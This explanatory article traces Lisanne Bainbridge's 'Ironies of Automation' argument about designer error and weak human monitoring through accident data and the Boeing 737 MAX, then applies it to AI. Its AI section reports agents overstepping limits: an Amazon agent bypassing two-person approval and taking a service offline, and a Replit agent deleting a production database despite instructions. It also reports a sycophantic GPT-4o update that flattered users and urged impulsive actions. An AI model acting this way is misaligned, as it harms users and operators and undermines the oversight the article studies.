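# Designer error as an irony of automation: Bainbridge's argument and its application to AI

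## What did Bainbridge say about designers' errors?

In *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper in the engineering journal *Automatica*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can enlarge the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. One of the ironies she described is that the designers of automatic equipment also make mistakes, which can be a large part of the trouble in running a plant. Several others explain why the person left watching the equipment is badly placed to notice when it goes wrong. Together they raise the question of who will catch designers' errors once the equipment is in operation, which applies to chemical plants, cockpits and now the oversight of AI systems.

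Bainbridge worked in human factors research, the study of how people and technical systems work together and how design shapes human error. She knew plant operators' work first-hand because, as a research assistant in the early 1960s, she had followed one around a paper mill, noting everything he did and what information he had. She presented the first version of *Ironies of Automation*, uninvited, at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden in September 1982. By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited the paper, according to a retrospective with the same title (Strauch, 2017).

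Bainbridge writes mainly about process control, the running of industrial processes such as those in chemical works and power stations, though she takes some examples from aircraft. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows at their target values. The operator is the person who runs or watches the process. In a highly automated plant, the operator still has to monitor the equipment and, if it is not working properly, either take over or call someone more experienced. Plants differ in how much they automate. For example, normal running and shutdown may be automatic while operators handle start-up and abnormal conditions manually.

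Many people at the time wanted to remove operators altogether. Strauch recalls that managers, designers and regulators called for this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which investigators attributed partly to operator error. In aviation, Wiener and Curry described the same temptation to "automate human error out of the system" in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980).

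### The designer's attitude and its two ironies

Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, say she defined it as a solution that expands a problem and so makes something worse. Their version resembles her summary, which warns that automation may expand the problems with the operator. But it is stronger than her own definition, because a change can have the opposite of the expected result and still leave the plant better off than before.

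Bainbridge says a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore want to eliminate them from the system. She finds two ironies in this attitude.

The first irony is that "designer errors can be a major source of operating problems". A designer error is a mistake someone makes when specifying, building or configuring a system, which causes problems later, in operation. Wiener and Curry illustrate how automation allows such mistakes with the example of an airline crew at Denver who abandoned a take-off because of a false stall warning and ran off the end of the runway. They remark that if a computer had made the choice between stopping and going, it would have been "in the hands of some distant software designer". A person would still have made the decision, but earlier and without seeing the situation.

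Bainbridge offers little evidence for this first irony. She says that people who had collected data on designer error were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret. Some types of error are reported more readily than others, and people may disagree about where an error began. She therefore claims only that designer errors *can* be a major source of problems, and doesn't estimate what proportion they cause.

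Wiener and Curry recount an accident that shows how hard it can be to settle where an error originated. The Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, had a device that sensed a loss of engine power on take-off and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow. It was meant to stop a crew from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. On a flight out of Los Angeles, a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the propeller of a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also healthy, and people died when the aircraft ditched in the Pacific. An investigator could attribute the accident to crew error, to a broken part, or to the design of a device that one broken hose could set off. Unwanted feathering was not unusual on this type of aircraft, which favours the design explanation but does not exclude the others. Bainbridge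 later warned more generally, in *Processes underlying human performance* (2021), the online edition of a chapter she wrote in 1995, that an individual may make an error for which the responsibility lies with poor equipment or poor system design.

The second irony is that designers who try to eliminate the operator still need one for every task they could not work out how to automate. The result can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to supporting the person who has to do them. Bainbridge says this approach causes the problems she discusses in the rest of her paper. Designer error gets only a few lines and is easy to overlook. For example, when Hollnagel and Dekker list three of her ironies, they include the leftover tasks but omit the designer's mistakes.

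### The argument in steps

The claim that operators must catch designers' errors, and mostly cannot, therefore combines the first irony with what Bainbridge says about monitoring. The paper does not present it as a single argument. In the reconstruction below, points labelled "stated" are ones she wrote, and points labelled "inferred" come from combining the two.

1. Stated: designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and automate in order to do without one.
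2. Stated: designers make errors as well, and these can be a major source of operating problems.
3. Inferred: automation does not rid the process of human error. It takes away some errors by operators and adds some by designers, which lie in the equipment until circumstances bring them out.
4. Stated: designers cannot automate everything, so an operator stays on to monitor the equipment and to take over when it fails.
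5. Inferred: some of those failures come from designers' errors, so the operator's job includes catching the designer's mistakes.
6. Stated: people are bad at monitoring equipment that rarely fails, and the job erodes the skills they need for taking over.
7. Inferred: operators will miss many designers' errors or notice them too late. The designer ends up depending on the person whose unreliability was the reason for automating.

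The inferences are modest, and Strauch reads the paper in much the same way. On his account, operators must remain available because a complex design may contain unrecognised flaws. Bainbridge's argument depends mainly on the claim that people monitor automation badly, which she defends at length.

### Why operators miss errors

The share of the automation's errors that the operator notices and corrects in time can be called the catch rate. Bainbridge does not use the term, but much of her paper is about what lowers it.

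Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens. She concludes that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm system is not working, and an operator will not watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. Managers used to deal with this by making operators keep a written log of readings, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

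Besides paying attention, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, where the variables should follow a particular course over time, this takes special training or special displays. When a computer makes the decisions, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, because it works faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. The operator can judge only at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which to accept. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

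She wrote this about computer decisions in general and does not distinguish designer errors from breakdowns, but it applies more strongly to designer errors. Checking the equipment against its design can reveal a broken part, but not an error in the design itself, because the computer may be following its rules perfectly. The operator is left with a sense that the result looks odd, which is the weakest of the checks Bainbridge considers.

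Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. Suppose a tank begins to leak and a controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The operator sees no change until the valve is fully open, when the controller can no longer compensate and the level falls. In Bainbridge's word, the controller has "camouflaged" the failure by counteracting the changes that would have revealed it. Wiener and Curry report a similar problem in aviation, where autopilots disengage so gently that the crew does not notice. After one such disengagement, a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic went into a steep descending spiral and lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

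An operator who notices a problem must also correct it in time, and Bainbridge's concern is that the operator may lack the skill to do so. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with the fewest possible actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay with disuse, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. On taking over, such an operator may set the process swinging, and will then find it hard to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of a clumsy correction.

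Knowledge decays in a similar way. People recall more easily what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who must take over suddenly has to act on minimal information. The operator also needs more skill than usual at that point, because something is probably already wrong with the process.

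Bainbridge notes, however, that operators in manual control often get enough feedback within seconds to correct their own mistakes. In *Processes underlying human performance*, she says that people can be good at detecting and recovering from their errors if they have a suitable interface and training. This evidence concerns people's own errors, not a machine's, but it does suggest that how often people catch errors depends heavily on the job the designer has created.

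### Remedies and her doubts about them

Bainbridge offers several remedies and finds difficulties with most of them. An operator who must notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help, "even alarms on alarms". But too many flashing red lights confuse people. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747. Screens could show the target values next to the actual ones, but operators will not watch a screen if the computer almost never fails. A computer that can generate the targets could also do the comparison itself. Artificially raising the failure rate to keep people alert would make them distrust the system.

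She also wants automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a gradual decline in performance is hard for a person monitoring the system to notice. Engineers usually consider such a gradual decline under strain a virtue. If a person must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if that is not the most technically efficient way. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the reasoning back to where the disagreement starts. Working this way gives up some of the speed that the designer wanted from a computer. Bainbridge also cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

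Operators can maintain their skills through practice, either with a short period of manual control in every shift or on a simulator. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and a designer error that survives into operation is quite likely to be such a fault. Training therefore has to cover general problem-solving strategies. Written procedures are not enough because they cannot cover every possibility, and Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they so rarely need manual intervention.

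In some cases, she would remove the operator from the emergency response. She argued that if shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a failure can develop within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. This is sensible, but it relies again on designers, who may also make errors in the shutdown system.

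### Whether automation makes things worse

Bainbridge concludes that automating a process does not necessarily remove its difficulties. She does not claim that automation does more harm than good, and her argument does not show that it does. Wiener and Curry, who share many of her worries, point to the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are flying towards terrain. Pilots complained of its frequent false alarms, but accidents in which aircraft flew into terrain fell dramatically after the United States Congress made the device compulsory in 1974.

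A small model shows how both things can be true. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let *h* be the error rate of manual work, *d* the error rate of the automation, *c* the catch rate, and *w* the rate at which the operator wrongly overrides output that was correct. Automation with a human check does better than manual work when

*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)*w* < *h*

The first term counts the automation's errors that the operator lets through, and the second counts correct results that the operator spoils. Suppose that manual work goes wrong 1% of the time and the automation 0.5% of the time, and that the operator catches 60% of the automation's errors and never overrides it wrongly. The total is then 0.5% × 0.4, or 0.2%, a fifth of the manual rate. Now let the operator wrongly override 0.3% of correct results. That adds almost 0.3%, the total returns to about 0.5%,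 and the check gains nothing. Automation still produces half as many errors as manual work, and it would do so if the operator caught none of its errors and left everything alone. (The model treats all errors as equally harmful, which in a real plant they are not.)

The result changes when the case for automating depends on the catch rate. Suppose the automation goes wrong 2% of the time and manual work 1%, and ignore cases where the operator wrongly overrides the automation. A designer who assumes that the operator will catch 60% of the automation's errors expects a total error rate of 0.8% and concludes that the automated plant will do better than the manual one. That is true only if the operator catches more than half of the errors. The irony is that the designer relies on the operator to catch errors but designs the job in a way that lowers the catch rate. If months of watching a quiet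 panel, with little practice and no means of following the computer's decisions, reduce the catch rate to 20%, the total is 1.6%, and the plant would have done better under manual control.

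## Do accident records and later research bear her out?

Accident records support Bainbridge's claim that designer errors can be a major source of operating problems. Estimates of design's share range from a quarter to four-fifths, largely because researchers counted different things. The records are much weaker evidence on whether automation adds more errors than it removes, and on how often operators catch designers' errors.

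### How researchers took up the point

The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known form in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), which distinguished two ways in which people contribute to disasters. Active failures are errors and rule violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by front-line staff such as pilots, train drivers and control room operators. Latent failures are earlier decisions, mostly by designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. Their harm can lie dormant for years, until they combine with some local trigger. Reason called front-line staff "the inheritors of system defects" and compared latent failures to pathogens that a body carries without symptoms.

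Reason does not cite Bainbridge, and his claim is broader than hers. One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. He points to overwork, undermanning and pressure from managers to keep to the schedule, none of which involves automation. He also traces latent failures mainly to senior decision makers, so evidence that latent failures are common does not by itself show that designers often make errors.

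Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley came closer to Bainbridge's point in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They called it "abuse" to automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation, much like Bainbridge's arbitrary collection of leftover tasks. The two argued that automation moves error from the operator to the designer. Their example was the weight-on-wheels sensor, which detects whether an aircraft is on the ground. A designer can use the sensor to lock equipment that would be dangerous in flight, so that a pilot can't use it too early. But if the sensor fails to register a landing, the lock also stops the pilot from using the equipment on the ground. In computing, David Patterson made the same point in a 2002 slide, *ACME: The Automation Irony*, and added that design errors are harder to detect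 and fix than operator errors.

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems mostly work because people adapt to make up for deficient design. They cite a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthetic teams who had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to go through an elaborate set-up routine before every operation, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen. Workarounds like this do not appear in accident databases. If they are common, accident data understate how well operators catch designers' errors.

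Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compared Bainbridge's paper with accidents in the decades after it. In 2013 a Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too slowly and struck the edge of the runway, killing three people. One pilot had reduced thrust by hand, which made the automatic throttle switch to a mode that did not control airspeed. The only sign of the switch was a small change on a display. Boeing had not told its customers that this could happen, so neither the pilots nor their instructors knew. The throttle had not malfunctioned, and investigators attributed the accident partly to the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed.

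Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved, because the people who stay on to deal with a system's flaws bring weaknesses of their own.

### What the figures count

Reason cites an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, of 180 significant events that it learned of in 1983 and 1984. Its analysts identified 387 root causes and classed 33% as design deficiencies and 52% as human performance problems. Reason says that operators initiated only about 8% of the total. He does not show the calculation, but the category "failure to follow procedures" comes to 8%. Lack of knowledge or training accounts for another 9%. Blaming operators for that as well would raise their share to about 17%, which is still only about half the share for design.

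Kinnersley and Roelen (2007), writing in *Safety Science*, found a root cause in design in 51% of the aviation cases they examined and 46% of the nuclear ones. The highest figure, 79%, comes from the chemical industry. Kidam and Hurme (2012), in *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents*, found at least one design error in 224 of 284 accidents from an international database. They also report a much lower average, 25%, in studies that another researcher reviewed in 1984.

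Chemical plants did not necessarily get worse between the earlier studies and Kidam and Hurme's. Many of the earlier researchers asked whether design was the *primary* cause of an accident, while Kidam and Hurme counted every accident to which it contributed. They also selected accidents involving major equipment, where they acknowledge that design errors are probably more common. Attitudes had changed too, since many designers in the 1970s refused to accept the term "design error". A share of accidents is also different from a share of causes. If every accident had four causes and one of them lay in design, design would contribute to 100% of accidents but make up 25% of causes. In a companion study, Kidam and Hurme found that design made up about 25% of all contributing causes.

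Kidam and Hurme's definition of a design error also raises the figure. They took it from J. R. Taylor, who in 1975 proposed counting a design error whenever someone changes the design or operating procedures after an incident. This is practical for sorting old reports, but it relies on hindsight. Investigators of an explosion will usually recommend some change to the plant, and the original design then counts as an error even if it was reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. The definition can also miss errors, because a bad design that nobody changes does not count. The figure also depends on how causes are classified. Some companies used to record bad weather as the root cause of storm damage, whereas Kidam and Hurme blame a designer who did not allow for the worst case.

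Most of the errors in these studies were in plant and equipment, not in automation. The largest categories in the chemical study were poor layout, at 17% of design errors, and neglected chemical reactions and badly chosen process conditions, at 16% each. Automation and instrumentation made up about 3%. That category covers inadequate automation, so some of these accidents may have happened because the designer automated too little. The figures show that design errors matter, but not that automation adds more errors than it removes.

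A study by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, comes closer to that question because it covered only control system failures. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the analysis of 34 incidents from its first edition of 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes: 44% inadequate specification, 15% design and implementation, 6% installation and commissioning, 20% changes after commissioning, and 15% operation and maintenance. The first three add up to 65%, so the primary cause of about two-thirds of the failures was present before anyone began to operate the system. Many of the later changes were probably designer errors too, in the sense that someone reconfigured the system wrongly.

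| Source | Cases | What the percentage measures | Design share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear industry analysis cited by Reason | 180 events | Share of 387 root causes | 33% |
| Kinnersley and Roelen | Aviation; nuclear | Cases with a root cause in design | 51%; 46% |
| Kidam and Hurme | 284 chemical accidents | Cases with at least one design error | 79% |
| HSE | 34 control-system incidents | Primary cause present before operation | 65% |

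HSE's sample is small and was meant to show that people could have prevented these failures. More importantly, it includes only incidents that began with a control system going wrong, so it can't show how many accidents control systems prevented or what operators would have done without them. A fair test would compare error rates for the same work done manually and automatically, which none of these studies does.

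The trend in aviation accidents is some evidence about automation's overall effect. Strauch notes that when Bainbridge published her paper, the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. When he wrote, the most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet was the San Francisco crash four years earlier. He credits better hardware and software, including systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft, and better training, procedures and oversight. Flying became much safer while it became more automated, but this trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation. *Reflections on Human Error* (1989) had raised the possibility that automation would lead people to make fewer but more critical errors, and a fall in the number of accidents is compatible with that.

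### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. They are a good test of Bainbridge's argument because investigators documented both the design and what three crews did when it went wrong.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up but the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, so one faulty sensor could cause the same dangerous movement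 repeatedly.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company classed this hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less demanding safety requirements. It chose this class because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed this assumption. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the expected response time as three seconds.

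Boeing checked the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a false sensor reading. The pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that a false reading would set off.

Airline pilots knew even less. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), in its *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019), found that neither the flight manual nor pilot training covered MCAS. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which the Lion Air aircraft lacked.

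On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air engineer in Denpasar fitted that aircraft with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook throughout to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The pilots trimmed it back up each time, then noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim and landed safely.

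A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the captain kept countering it while the first officer tried to complete a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Air traffic control added to their workload with eight heading changes. The pilots never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser. The captain then handed over control without explaining how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

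In March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. By then the FAA had issued an emergency directive on how to respond to a false reading. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, probably used them. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was evidently on again. MCAS activated once more and the aircraft dived.

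The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It did not analyse the pilots' actions, because the national investigations were still under way.

The case fits Bainbridge's argument only in part. Her argument starts with a designer who automates to do without an unreliable operator, but Boeing added MCAS to change how the aircraft handled. Hollnagel and Dekker say the purpose was to smooth out differences from earlier models for certification. The next part of her argument fits well, because a faulty sensor exposed a designer error already in the aircraft. That error was not the only cause of the accident. KNKT found that a proper installation test should have revealed the bad sensor, and it also criticised the airline's procedures and the crew's coordination.

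Boeing also openly relied on the operator to catch the designer's mistakes, a reliance Bainbridge only implies. It accepted a less serious hazard classification because it expected pilots to catch the error, but its design made the error harder to catch. The designer in the earlier numerical example makes the same mistake.

Her explanation of why operators fail fits only in part. Her concern that people lose attention after hours of watching a quiet panel does not apply, because these pilots were flying by hand, minutes after take-off, and the warnings were impossible to miss. They had trouble working out what was wrong, which matches her concerns about too many alarms and about computers whose decisions people cannot follow. There is little sign that automation had eroded their skills, which was another of her worries. The Lion Air first officer handled the aircraft poorly, but his training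 records already showed such difficulties, and KNKT does not trace them to automation.

One of the three crews recovered. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would recover, but they show that Boeing could not count on a prompt and correct response. Even the successful crew went through several activations before using the switches. Hollnagel and Dekker write that the pilots "didn't stand much of a chance", which is a little too strong, since one crew landed safely. KNKT suggests that this crew had an advantage because the engineer had told them about the aircraft's earlier faults before they left Denpasar.

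Boeing's revised design relied less on pilots. Air101 (2019) reported that MCAS would compare readings from both sensors, stay inactive if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and activate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved.

### Does "designer error" only move the blame?

Blaming the designer instead of the operator in cases like this may only move the blame from one person to another. An expert quoted in the magazine article *Making Automation Work* even says that "there is no such thing as operator error", but designers also work with limited time and information, under managers and rules they did not choose. Boeing's assumptions about pilots, for example, were consistent with FAA guidance. If circumstances excuse the pilot, they may also excuse the engineer, the engineer's manager and the regulator, and hindsight makes all of them look more careless than they were.

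The objection is right about blame, but a designer error need not be anyone's fault. Reason regards mistaken decisions as inevitable in design and management, so he sees the task as detecting their consequences and recovering from them. He wants safety specialists to look for latent failures before an accident instead of concentrating on operators' errors. He concedes that the idea would fail if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight. Boeing could have looked for this failure before any airline flew the aircraft, by running a simulator test that began with a false sensor reading. The test would have shown how pilots coped with all the warnings at once.

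## Who is the designer when the automation is an AI system?

After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could state the rules that MCAS followed and say which of them were bad. Nobody can do the same for a large AI model, because its behaviour comes from a training process its developers set up, not from rules they wrote. This makes designers' errors harder to find and divides the designer's work among more people, including the person using the system.

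### From written rules to training

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring assumes decisions that, in her words, "can be fully specified". A computer making such decisions can go wrong by departing from its rules or by following bad ones. An engineer can find departures afterwards by checking the computer's actions against its specification.

A trained model has no such list of rules. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, notes in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that even developers often don't know which features of a situation their system relies on.

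OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. Developers take a model that has had a first, general stage of training and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers choose the signals and how much each one counts, but not the answers the model gives.

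AI developers do write down what they want. OpenAI has a document called the Model Spec, which among other things discourages sycophancy, or pleasing users at the expense of honesty. But a model does not execute the Spec as a controller executes its program. People can use the document to recognise bad behaviour, but not to trace its cause. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

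### Where errors can enter

A designer's error can enter an AI system through its training objective. In 2026 OpenAI explained a harmless example, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. One reward signal used to train "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT had offered, happened to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. Gizmodo reported that engineers found the faulty signal by using a coding tool to compare training outputs with and without the words. The next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training by then, and it had the habit too.

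Errors also come from the data. If some situations or groups of people are rare in the training set, the model will do worse on them. Endsley notes that this has happened in hiring and facial recognition. The developers may not know about the gap, and users, who had no part in the training, are even less likely to know about it.

Designers can also make errors in the product built around the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. One was a new instruction to be less wordy, which harmed the quality of the code. Another was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but a coding error made it do so on every later turn, and The Decoder reported that the tool became forgetful and repetitive. This was a conventional software bug of a kind Bainbridge would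 have recognised, and it got through Anthropic's reviews. At first, neither the company's own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems users reported.

The organisation that deploys a system also makes design decisions, especially with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents and concludes that what people can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's configuration as well as the model. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person approval required for such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent might have behaved differently with either a better model or narrower permissions.

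Finally, users write instructions, which makes them designers in a small way. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how giving a model a specific task can make it leave out hazards that it would otherwise report. A user who words a request too narrowly has made a mistake in specifying the system, and is also the overseer who has to notice when the AI goes wrong. Someone who forgot to ask about a hazard may well not notice that the answer omits it. But users get quick feedback on many of their mistakes and can reword the request, which Bainbridge's operators could not do with a designer's error.

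Users are not to blame for everything that follows from their instructions. Wang and colleagues also describe a coding agent from the firm Replit that deleted a company founder's production database after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

### When AI does the designing

AI systems also write software and help design products, which a person then reviews. The AI is now in the designer's position, and the human designer has become something like Bainbridge's operator.

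Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, expect that as such systems improve and make fewer errors, people will check the systems' work less, so any single error will be more likely to go unnoticed. They also expect the systems to misunderstand what people want, particularly when a requirement is so obvious that nobody states it.

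Products can improve even with less checking. If an AI designer's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the share of designs with an uncaught error still halves, from 0.8% to 0.4%. Less checking is more dangerous when one error can spread to many products. Wang and colleagues report that an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the fault shipped in more than 170 apps.

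Designers have mixed views of AI. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, read more than 120 articles and 62 Reddit discussions by user experience designers. Most welcomed help with repetitive work, but some doubted that AI saved time once they had to verify its output, and some worried about the loss of design skills. These are opinions and do not show that anyone's skills have declined.

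### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update is a useful test of Bainbridge's argument because the company published a fairly detailed account of its own error. The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

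Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

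The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints from users before the company withdrew the update. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

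Bainbridge's claim that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems fits this case well, although OpenAI was not trying to replace an unreliable operator, which was her starting point. The training did what its designers had set it up to do, with no broken part or interference from an attacker, but the result was not what they wanted.

Bainbridge's account of monitoring fits less well. The testers were actively using the model rather than watching a quiet panel for a rare failure, and some of them sensed a problem. But like the operator she describes who can judge only whether a computer's decisions look acceptable, they had trouble defending a feeling that something was off against good test results. The human check partly worked, but the people responsible for the release overruled it.

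Users had no duty to monitor the model, yet they helped to catch the error within days. They had also helped to cause and conceal it, since their ratings rewarded agreeable answers and the users in the A/B test liked the result. One person may easily enjoy a flattering answer and miss the fault, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and enough of them recognised the pattern. This kind of detection works for faults that are common and easy to see, but it would work much less well for an error that appeared in one conversation in a million or that users could not recognise.

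The problem was also easier to fix than one in a plant or an aircraft, because OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it for everyone. Restoring it could not undo anything people had already done on the newer version's advice.

### An attempt to count designers' errors

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure designers' part in AI failures. The researchers started with 1,256 incidents from a public database, nearly all known through news reports. They used a language model to pick out those that happened at work and match them to a list of job tasks. They call each appearance of a task in an incident a "task occurrence", and one incident can include several.

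They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about what an AI system should be like for each task, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as practical and imaginative. They then used the language model to assess, from the news reports, whether the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want and whether the incident would still have happened without that trait. If the surveyed developers had preferred the unwanted trait, the researchers attributed the mismatch to developers.

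| Stage | Incidents | Task occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| In the database | 1,256 | – |
| At work | 286 | – |
| Matched to a job task | 214 | 482 |
| Caused by a mismatch | 179 | 378 |
| Mismatch attributed to developers | – | 293 |

The paper's main results are that mismatches caused about 83% of the incidents and that developers may be responsible for about 74% of the mismatched task occurrences. Some of its figures do not agree. A diagram shows 293 of the 378 mismatched occurrences attributed to developers, or 77.5%, while the text gives 73.6%, which would be about 278. The abstract mentions 1,524 incident reports, but the body counts 1,387 news reports for the 286 workplace incidents and 983 for the 214 that matched a task. These discrepancies do not change the broad result. On either count, about 60% of all 482 task occurrences are attributed to developers, which is lower than the 74%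 figure suggests.

The method has more serious problems. In 58.8% of the mismatched task occurrences, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". The researchers define basic as fast and simple "even if less perfect", and precise as highly skilled. Almost any mistake by an AI system could count as a lack of precision, because a more skilled system would almost always have avoided it. So the 83% may largely just mean that AI systems were involved in incidents because they made mistakes.

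Two researchers reviewed the language model's judgements on 100 incidents and agreed with nearly all of them. They may have been more likely to agree because they saw the model's answers before making their own judgements. The agreement suggests that the model reads news reports much as people do, but it does not show that the model or people can tell from a report what would have happened with a different system. The authors acknowledge that their approach cannot definitively establish causes.

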